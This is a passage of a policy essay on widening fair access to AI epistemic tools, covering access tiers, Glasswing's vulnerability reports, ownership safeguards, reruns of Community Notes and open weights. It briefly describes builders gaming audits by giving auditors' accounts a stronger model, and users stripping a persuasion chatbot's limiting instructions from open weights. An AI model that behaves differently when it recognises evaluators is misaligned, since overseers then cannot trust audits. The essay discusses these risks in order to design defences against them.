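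The most useful change would be to connect these controls. OpenAI already allows case-by-case exceptions to some of its rules for approved partners after reviewing their safeguards. It could use the same process to approve campaign texting vendors that identify their clients, use registered numbers, label the assistant in its first message and keep a record of its claims for later inspection. OpenAI would then know who is sending the messages and roughly how many people receive them. A school board candidate could use an approved vendor without interpreting the policy alone. Deceptive groups would still go elsewhere, but they would have to register with the carriers and follow disclosure laws, or risk being caught by someone who can see their messages.

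## Cheaper or earlier access for public-interest users

A *public-interest access tier* reserves cheaper, earlier or fuller access to an AI tool for groups such as journalists, researchers, charities and public bodies. Similarly, if OpenAI approved campaign texting vendors one at a time, known customers would get a permission that strangers lack. With such a tier, the provider doesn't have to catch anyone breaking a rule. The hard part is reaching people who would otherwise go without the tool and who can act on what they learn.

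### A discount, a head start or a reserved capability

A discount helps groups that want a tool but can't afford it. It narrows the gap between them and richer users, but it never puts them ahead, because richer users such as hedge funds can pay full price for the same tool.

Early access helps most when public-interest users can protect people by acting first, for example by fixing a software flaw before criminals find it. Selling early access to forecasts instead puts traders ahead of public-interest users. Any head start is also temporary, so an organisation that needs a year to train its staff may gain nothing from it.

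A reserved capability is available only to users in the tier. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. Restricting access makes sense for abilities that are dangerous in the wrong hands. It is harder to justify for forecasting or research synthesis, where most of the people shut out would be harmless.

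Discounts and head starts are partly interchangeable, because AI keeps getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a charity with a 75% discount can afford today what it could otherwise afford in about six and a half months (ln 4 / ln 13 = 0.54 years). Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that quality-adjusted prices fall much more slowly, by about 52% a year, which would make the same discount equivalent to a head start of almost two years.

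### What charities, universities and newsrooms can get

Charities can already get chatbots cheaply. Anthropic charges them $8 per user per month on its Team plan, with a minimum of five users, according to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for nonprofits*. OpenAI charges $8 for ChatGPT Business if the charity pays annually and $10 if it pays monthly, and gives larger charities up to 75% off its Enterprise plan. OpenAI's discount was only 20% to 25% when Anthropic launched its programme in December 2025, according to Future of Good's *Anthropic partners with Benevity, Blackbaud and Candid to widen non-profit AI access*, so competition may have helped lower prices.

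OpenAI's charity discount doesn't cover its API, the service that lets software send requests to a model in bulk. A charity can use discounted ChatGPT to ask a question about one document, but it pays full price if its own software asks the same question about 50,000 documents. Bulk work like this is the use of AI that could most change what a small group can find out.

Universities usually negotiate their own deals. In 2025 California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months to give some 460,000 students and 63,000 staff access to ChatGPT. That comes to about $1.80 per person per month, although the cost per active user is higher if some of them don't log in.

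Newsroom programmes tend to be smaller but sometimes pay for people as well as software. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft pledged up to $10 million through the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, half in cash and half in credits. Each of the first five newsrooms could hire an AI fellow for two years. A fellow who knows the newsroom's work is probably more useful than a cheaper subscription, but a newsroom that relies on OpenAI's money has a reason to cover the company less critically.

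### Who qualifies, and how they prove it

Charity status is easy to check but a poor guide to who serves the public. A freelance reporter or a for-profit local newspaper doesn't qualify as a charity, while a research foundation that an industry set up to promote its views might. Anthropic accepts US charities, schools and some healthcare organisations, and excludes government agencies, political campaigns, universities and healthcare systems.

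A provider could instead ask applicants what they want to find out, who will use the answer and whether they will publish it. Reading these applications takes time, so it makes sense only for large allowances and reserved capabilities. For an $8 seat, checking charity status is enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Goodstack to verify charities. Verification takes two or three minutes for Anthropic's Team plan. Canadian applicants typically need a 15-character registration number (Goldberg 2026, *AI Discounts for Canadian Nonprofits & Charities*). A check like this can confirm that a charity exists, but a lobbying firm can set up a real charity as a front. For larger grants, the provider should ask who the applicant's main funders are and publish the answer.

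Stricter checks can also shut out the people who most need help. An investigator in a repressive country may not be able to reveal their identity safely. An organisation such as GIJN, the network of investigative journalists, could vouch for that person without giving the provider a name. National security rules may make such anonymous access impossible for the strongest models. After a US order in June 2026 restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

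### Usage limits, support, appeals and renewal

Discounted access encourages resale. A charity that buys 50 seats at $8 a month and needs only 20 could rent the other 30 to a marketing firm at $15 each and make $210 a month. Named accounts and a cap on total use limit this, but a tight monthly cap also hurts investigative teams, which may use almost nothing for two months and then need to read a huge leak in a week. Letting them carry over unused allowance would help.

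Monitoring can catch resale too, but it's a problem for reporters with confidential sources. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse, so a newsroom investigating Anthropic would be unwise to upload its notes. Anthropic is developing a system that runs these checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, and newsrooms would need something like it.

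Many eligible groups won't use a tier without help. Anthropic's *Claude for Nonprofits* describes a free course and a pilot with more than 60 organisations that receive money from three US charitable funders. The five-seat minimum disadvantages the smallest groups, because one person working alone would pay $40 a month for five seats but $20 for an ordinary Claude Pro subscription.

A provider or government that chooses recipients privately can favour its friends. In late June 2026 the US government let Anthropic restore its Mythos 5 model to more than 100 American organisations. The government didn't say how it would vet them, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". A fair access tier needs published criteria, written reasons for each refusal, and an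 outside reviewer who can overturn refusals.

Access can also end suddenly. The restriction on Mythos 5 began on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from that model and from Fable 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. A provider can promise six months' notice of its own decisions, though it can't promise to defy a government. It can also name a fallback model in advance so that a hospital's forecasts don't stop during a strike.

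### Glasswing gave defenders more flaws than they could fix

The best-documented restricted release is that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws that attackers would also like to know about. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to defenders first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

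In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had to work quickly.

The model found flaws much faster than people could deal with them. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had reported 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review of Anthropic's public ledger of these findings by the security firm VulnCheck, counts only 217 marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers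 but not marked as fixed. By these counts, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this count includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whatever its status in the ledger. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes since early September, but Anthropic's count rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) quoted at the time in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Even at the pace of Anthropic's count, fixing the other 4,458 reported flaws would take about three and a half years, though some won't need a fix.

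Much of the time goes to checking the findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 17% of them by November, and Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. In one set of flaws, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

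Companies with large security teams benefited more from the same early access. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release had over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The 217 and the 629 both exclude fixes that partners make to their own products, so they understate what Glasswing achieved. Judging by these figures, though, volunteers seem to have needed time and staff more than a longer list of flaws. Anthropic's credits were worth up to 25 times its cash donations, and a more even split might have led to more fixes in open-source software.

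Sending fewer, better reports also seems to help. Cornelißen's small AI scanning project checks each flaw and includes reproducible proof. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects.

The same limit applies to epistemic AI tools. If a newsroom can check only ten leads a week, a tool that produces 300 helps it little more than a tool that produces ten good ones.

### $2,400 a day against $20 a month

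Public-interest users also have far less computation than the people who build these tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 21 working days, that comes to $50,400, which is about 2,500 times the price of a $20 monthly subscription and would buy 525 charity seats for a year.

Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay. Comparing that value with the price of a $20 plan exaggerates the gap somewhat, because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and a heavy user of the plan may get much more than $20 of computation at those prices. If the plan provides $200 worth, the OpenAI researcher in the comparison still uses about 250 times as much. The gap has also been growing quickly.

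Support for outside academics has been closer in value to the subscription than to an in-house researcher's budget. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered them up to $1,000 in API credits, an amount the median OpenAI researcher would use in less than half a day.

### When a modest budget is enough

A single forecast doesn't need much computation, since Bridgewater's system gained little after the first few runs. More searching can even make a research report's citations less reliable.

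Extra computation helps more when there is a lot of material to search and each discovery is easy to check. Suppose a reporter has 40,000 pages of port safety records and wants every case in which an inspector reversed a finding. At about 500 tokens (word fragments) per page, that is 20 million tokens. At Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens for Mythos 5.2, reading everything once costs $160. Ten passes with different questions cost $1,600, plus the charge for the answers. The reporter needs much more computation than a $20 subscription provides, but only for a week or two.

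A modest budget is least likely to be enough when the user has an opponent. A lobbying firm can prepare a reply to every argument a patients' group might make, and if the group gets a bigger budget, the firm can increase its own. Forethought's worry about the rich getting richer is about this situation, and a discount won't solve it. Pooling the groups' money might help more. If 500 groups each got $100 in credits, each could buy 12 forecasts at FutureSearch's price of $8, and many would ask the same questions. A shared service with the same $50,000 could answer 6,250 different questions and publish every answer.

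Providers should define a minimum allowance in terms of completed work, such as 20 forecasts and five research reports a month, because a fixed dollar amount may buy more or less work as models change. Roodman and Bye found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score is falling fast. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use so many more tokens. A charity that keeps asking the same kind of question can save money by switching to cheaper models, but it may save nothing if it always uses the newest model.

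### Voluntary schemes and legal rights

Research4Life shows that a voluntary scheme can last. Since 2002, publishers and United Nations agencies have used it to give universities, hospitals and other non-profit institutions in poorer countries access to academic journals. Institutions in the poorest countries pay nothing, and those in a second group of countries generally pay up to $1,500 a year. Basing eligibility on country makes it easy to check, but excludes poor institutions elsewhere, such as a struggling college in India.

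Commercial pressure still affects the scheme. In January 2011 several publishers withdrew about 2,500 journals from it in Bangladesh, where they had started to find paying customers. They restored access after researchers protested. A tool maker could similarly withdraw cheaper access from charities that begin to look like potential paying customers.

In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a free tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, requires an application and is closed to most for-profit newsrooms. Journalists had often used CrowdTangle for stories that embarrassed Facebook, so Meta was paying for scrutiny of itself and could stop at any time.

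The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers studying risks to society have been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Most journalists don't qualify. A separate provision covers public data and is also open to researchers at non-profit groups.

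The regulator decides who qualifies, so a platform can't simply cut off a critic's access. But enforcement is slow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine came more than two years after the duty to provide access began to apply, too late for a researcher who wanted the data for an election in 2024.

A legal right works best for things that a company already has and would prefer to hide, such as platform data or records of how often its tool makes mistakes. A contract is probably better for computation, which costs money to provide and changes in value from year to year. A funder could require a tool maker to provide a set number of forecasts and reports to public-interest users for five years, with a penalty for stopping early. A voluntary scheme is quicker to set up and can let users try new models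 sooner, but they need a backup for anything important they build on it.

### How to tell whether a tier shifted the benefit

The number of accounts a provider gives away is a poor measure of who benefited. Suppose 1,000 groups join a tier, 300 of them would otherwise have gone without the tool, and 30 of those 300 make a different decision because of it. The tier changed 30 decisions, though the provider can advertise 1,000 accounts. If the tier cost $90,000, each changed decision cost $3,000, which is a good price for helping a hospital avoid a shortage but too much for helping a charity choose a different newsletter.

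A lottery is the best way to find out how many groups would have gone without a tool if the discounted tier didn't exist. If 400 qualified groups apply for 200 places, the provider can choose at random and survey both halves a year later. If 70% of the groups that lost the lottery bought a similar tool anyway, the tier mostly saved money for groups that would have had access without it. The provider should also report separately on very small groups and those outside rich countries, because high average take-up can hide low take-up among them.

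To find out whether decisions changed, the provider can ask a sample of users to record their plans before showing them the tool's answer. A hospital manager might write that the hospital won't stockpile, then see a 70% chance of a strike and place an order. Without the earlier note, the manager might mistakenly remember having planned to order all along. Some changed decisions will be mistakes, so someone also has to check later how they turned out.

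Mueller-Langer, Scheufen and Waelbroeck (2020) carried out roughly this kind of evaluation of Research4Life. They studied 798 research institutions in five developing countries and estimated that joining Research4Life's environmental science programme, which gives free access to journals, raised the number of papers an institution published by at least 43%. Lower-ranked institutions in remote areas, where researchers probably had the fewest other resources, gained less.

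## Ownership, open code and outside audits

A builder can end a charity discount, rewrite a usage policy or start selling early forecasts whenever its owners want. For example, Anthropic dropped its general ban on campaigning less than a year and a half after tightening its election rules, and no outsider had a vote on the change.

Suppose a hedge fund offers a public forecasting service $5 million a year to see every forecast an hour before everyone else. Several safeguards could block the deal, but each works only if someone can enforce it.

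| Device | Who can enforce it | How a builder can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The board and the state attorney general | Sell the tool to a company, or restructure |
| Public-benefit company status | Shareholders | Win a shareholder vote to drop it |
| Specific charter terms | Shareholders, or anyone with a veto | Amend the charter, or move the tool to another company |
| Funder conditions | The funder | Wait for the grant to end |
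| Open code and data | Anyone able to rerun the system, through publicity | Stop publishing new versions |
| Independent audit | The auditor, if free to publish | Narrow the audit or change auditors |

### Public-benefit companies

A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, which the directors must weigh against shareholders' returns. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue directors for getting that balance wrong, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. A hospital that relied on the company's forecasts couldn't sue. Shareholders can also vote to give up the status.

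OpenAI faced stronger enforcement because a nonprofit controlled it. In May 2025 it dropped a plan to end that control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), from New York University's law school, describes the result. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit held only 26% of the company at the time, but a special class of shares lets it appoint every director. It must give both attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of that power. The company must also report publicly on its mission every year, but can choose its own measures of progress.

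Small builders can't expect this much attention. The Grunin Center thinks the terms are probably due in large part to OpenAI's size and visibility, and warns that smaller companies could drift from their missions without anyone intervening. Outsiders may even struggle to check a company's legal form, since the researchers found no comprehensive public list of benefit corporations in Delaware, where they expect many to be registered.

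Being a public benefit corporation also doesn't determine how a company responds to political pressure. In early 2026 the Pentagon offered similar contracts to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed with an additional restriction, and says its contract has stronger guardrails than the one Anthropic was negotiating. Daily removals of the ChatGPT app then rose by 295%. Customers can punish a company for a decision they hear about, but they probably wouldn't hear about it if a company gave a hedge fund a one-hour head start.

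### Elicit left its nonprofit, and Metaculus changed its charter

Elicit is a research assistant that finds papers and extracts information from them. The nonprofit Ought created it and announced in September 2023 that it had sold the intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit, and transferred most of its staff there (Ought, 2023). Three board members with no financial interest in the new company made the decision, with an independent valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers.

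These steps helped ensure that Ought got a fair price, but they didn't give it control over what Elicit did next. Ought kept a stake in the company, but its announcement of the sale doesn't mention a veto. Ought also said it might resume its own work if Elicit returned profits, which gives the nonprofit a reason to want Elicit to make money. The sale let the tool grow. Elicit raised $9 million from investors and reported more than 200,000 users a month, including researchers at Harvard and the drug company Novartis.

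The sale also shows a general gap in charters. A charter covers only the organisation that adopted it, so a builder can keep its charter unchanged and still sell the software to someone the charter doesn't cover.

Metaculus became a public benefit corporation in 2022. Its charter commits it to developing the forecasting community, informing the decisions of people serving the public good, and increasing public access to information about forecasts of public interest, and it promised to report on these commitments every year (Metaculus, 2022). None of them would clearly prevent it from selling a hedge fund access to forecasts an hour before the public, because it could argue that it was still increasing public access.

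Metaculus had received $5.5 million from the funder Open Philanthropy that summer, shortly before the change. Whether or not the grant influenced the charter, a funder is often best placed to hold a small builder to its commitments, because it can withhold the next payment, though it has little power left after the last one.

A small builder could get longer-lasting protection by copying OpenAI's special shares. It could give an outside nonprofit a single share with no claim on profits but a veto over a few decisions, such as selling early access, ending free publication, or selling the company or its software. The builder should also have to announce any request to change these terms 60 days in advance. The nonprofit could still lose interest or become too friendly with the builder, so the charter should name a successor and let an outside body replace the nonprofit.

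Open code offers some protection if a company changes direction, because others can continue from the last public version. In June 2024 Metaculus's chief executive announced that the company would open its code (Turan, 2024). The company had earlier worried that forecasters would find ways to game its scoring, but a new scoring system had run for some time without problems. Metaculus kept the option of selling proprietary versions.

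Few people may be able to take over a large project. A developer at QURI, a nonprofit that makes forecasting software, told Turan in a reply that they didn't know of anyone who had copied QURI's main web applications and run them independently, though another developer had learned from its code. QURI has since moved into maintenance mode with no full-time employees. It has enough money for basic upkeep for at least four years, but it is closing two of its tools. Anyone who wants to revive them will need staff and money as well as the code.

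### How to rerun Community Notes

Outsiders can check X's Community Notes more closely because X publishes the code and data. Users write notes about misleading posts, and other users rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues say X has no button to promote or demote a note. But X can remove a note that breaks its general rules, or switch off the whole system.

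The software estimates how helpful a note is from this equation:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The last two numbers, f_u and f_n, are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0.

Take a baseline of 0.5 and two equally generous raters at opposite ends of the scale, +1 and −1. If both find a note helpful, the equation fits when i_n is 0.5 and f_n is 0. If only the first does, it fits when i_n is 0 and f_n is 0.5, so the software attributes the approval to viewpoint. Publication depends mainly on i_n, so only the first note has a good chance of appearing. (The real software uses many more ratings and adds further checks.)

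To rerun the system, an outsider needs to:

1. Download the notes, the ratings and the history of each note's status.
2. Download the code and put the data in the same folder.
3. Run the first stage, which estimates helpfulness and viewpoints, and then the second, which gives each note a status. According to X, an exact match requires data for the first stage that is one hour older than the data for the second.
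4. Compare the results with the statuses X assigned.
5. Change the data or the rules and run it again, to see which decisions depend on them.

This takes a long time, so *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) used only the first stage to keep the running time under 24 hours.

In *Request a Note* (2025), 99.7% of the recalculated note statuses matched X's. Only about 7% of notes become publicly visible, but even if every mismatch involved one of those, roughly 96% of visible notes would still match.

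Changing the data can expose weaknesses that X might not have looked for. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) removed the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters from the data, and 4,587 of the 152,565 previously visible notes disappeared.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, instead changed the model to use two scales of viewpoint rather than one, and fitted it to 212.9 million ratings. The first scale separated left from right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left and right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. They leave open whether X should publish more of the divisive notes, some of which may be less helpful.

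### What a rerun can't reveal

A rerun uses the ratings as submitted, so it can't show whether people rated honestly. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a post by an account called Shadow of Ezra. The account asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its "helpful" status. A rerun would reproduce that result. It also doesn't show whether a note is true, because the software measures agreement among raters.

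X's public code also doesn't show how AI contributors choose which posts to write notes on. Indicator found that eight of these contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Their own code could be steering them toward one party's posts, and someone reading X's public code couldn't tell why.

Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs exactly the published code. Nudo and colleagues couldn't reproduce undocumented rules or the timing of live updates. In July 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish all of X's code and invite outside reviewers to check that it matched the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Keeping that promise would address the problem, but Hutchinson notes in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that X's earlier offers of transparency fell short.

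Old decisions are also hard to check, because X keeps only its latest data release online. The release of 5 July 2026 had 55.7 million usable ratings, too few to repeat Andreou and Sirivianos's full analysis. The shortfall may have been temporary, since *Fact-check?* (2026) used an October release that covers notes from several years. Outside archives should still save every release.

X could also stop publishing the data, and it's unclear who could make it continue. European law can compel some access to platform data, and in July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's revised plan for giving researchers access. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers Only If They Last*, Samuel (2026) calls this a victory but doubts that a written promise is enough.

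X's licence doesn't require companies that build on its Community Notes algorithm to release their own code or data. Meta, TikTok and YouTube say they built similar systems on that algorithm, but *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the three had released its code or data.

### Trust lock-in and the case for public evaluation

Forethought thinks auditing will matter more as AI takes over software development. Anyone who can pay for enough computation will then be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. The harder problem will be getting people to trust the right ones. People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early leader can keep its position without deserving it. Someone with an agenda might build a tool that only looks neutral. Forethought thinks it may be more likely that a mediocre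 tool becomes popular first and its developer then, for commercial reasons, has it praise itself and disparage its rivals.

Users are unlikely to notice on their own that a competing tool is better. Suppose the leading claim checker is wrong 12% of the time and a new one is wrong 8% of the time. Someone who tests both on 20 claims can expect two or three errors from the first and one or two from the second, which is too small a difference to show which is better. An evaluator who tests both on 2,000 claims can expect about 240 errors from the first and 160 from the second, and can publish the result.

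Forethought wants tools that outsiders can audit, with records that can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. It also wants them developed by organisations whose incentives fit the public good. Such organisations often lack money, so it suggests they focus on evaluating tools publicly, which could cost less than building them and would put pressure on richer builders to improve. Metaculus does some of this with FutureEval, the forecasting benchmark it launched in February 2026. Metaculus also sells professional forecasters' services, so it could gain if the benchmark made AI look worse. Publishing the questions and results lets others check for this bias.

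Builders can game evaluations. A company that recognises an auditor's account could give it a stronger model or more searches than ordinary users get. A company that hires its own auditor can also pick a lenient one. Funders can reduce both problems by choosing the auditor and having it test through ordinary accounts with new questions. Forethought suggests changing evaluation methods from time to time so that builders can't train for one test. This makes scores harder to compare between years, so an evaluator should keep some tests unchanged and secret.

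A more basic objection is that evaluators leave it to others to build the tools. If well-meaning groups only write reports, a worse tool may become the default, and a ranking of five bad tools doesn't help much. Forethought acknowledges this danger. It also doubts that building early makes bad lock-in more likely, since some tool will get the early lead anyway. That is a good reason for a careful group to build if it can realistically reach many people, for example through a partnership with a browser or a large newspaper. A group likely to have only 2,000 users wouldn't gain that lead and would probably do more good as an evaluator.

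### Open weights or enforceable rules

A builder deciding whether to release a model's weights faces a conflict between two defensive aims, openness and control over how the model is used. Release widens access and allows inspection. People can keep using their copies even if the builder raises its prices or sells itself to a hedge fund, and auditors can test a copy without the builder seeing their questions. But the builder can no longer enforce its usage rules. A builder that keeps the model closed can enforce them, but users have to trust it to keep its promises.

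Inspection also has limits, because the weights are billions of numbers and an auditor can't tell from reading them why a tool rated one senator as less reliable than another. The main advantage of having the weights is that outsiders can run as many tests as they can afford on a version that the builder can't change. For example, they can swap the parties' names in 1,000 claims, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdicts change.

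A forecasting service that openly releases its system loses little ability to enforce its rules, because it already can't see customers trading on its forecasts elsewhere. But the release may not help a hospital much if the hospital can't afford to run the system. Publishing the forecasts, the method and a complete record would help more people.

A record of a tool's predictions can be useful even if its method stays secret. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) tests a system that tries to spot growing areas of medical research early. The paper doesn't disclose which information the system uses, but it works from a fixed copy of the data and seals the predictions with a time-stamp. The fixed copy matters because the database, PubMed, keeps changing. Updates issued by early October replaced about 1.3 million of the 40 million records in the August copy. Outsiders can use the sealed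 predictions to judge accuracy, but not to tell whether a client saw a forecast early. To check that, an auditor would also need the service's access logs.

Openness benefits a claim checker more, since misplaced trust is the main danger, but it also carries more risk. Someone with a downloaded copy could privately reword a piece of propaganda 500 times until it passed, while the operator of a hosted checker might notice the repeated attempts. Community Notes is less vulnerable because its decisions depend on ratings that people haven't yet given.

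A reasonable compromise for a claim checker is to make its methods public but keep the model on the builder's servers. The builder would publish the checker's rules, evidence and verdicts on public claims, and let outsiders test the current model in bulk without approving their questions. It could release each version's weights a year later, which would help auditors study old decisions without giving propagandists the current model. It could also deposit the current weights with a trustee, who would release them if the builder broke a specific promise, such as keeping the basic service free.

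Developers of a chatbot that is good at persuasion should usually host it themselves and keep its weights private, because anyone with the weights could remove the instructions that limit it to checked claims. Withholding the weights prevents little if campaigns can run an open-weight model that persuades nearly as well, so the case for withholding them is strongest when the model is clearly more persuasive than any open one.

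The provider of a hosted persuasion chatbot can still publish the instructions it gives the model and the list of claims it has checked. Auditors can read a random sample of conversations after the provider removes names and phone numbers. The auditors should choose the sample themselves and be free to publish their findings without the provider's approval.
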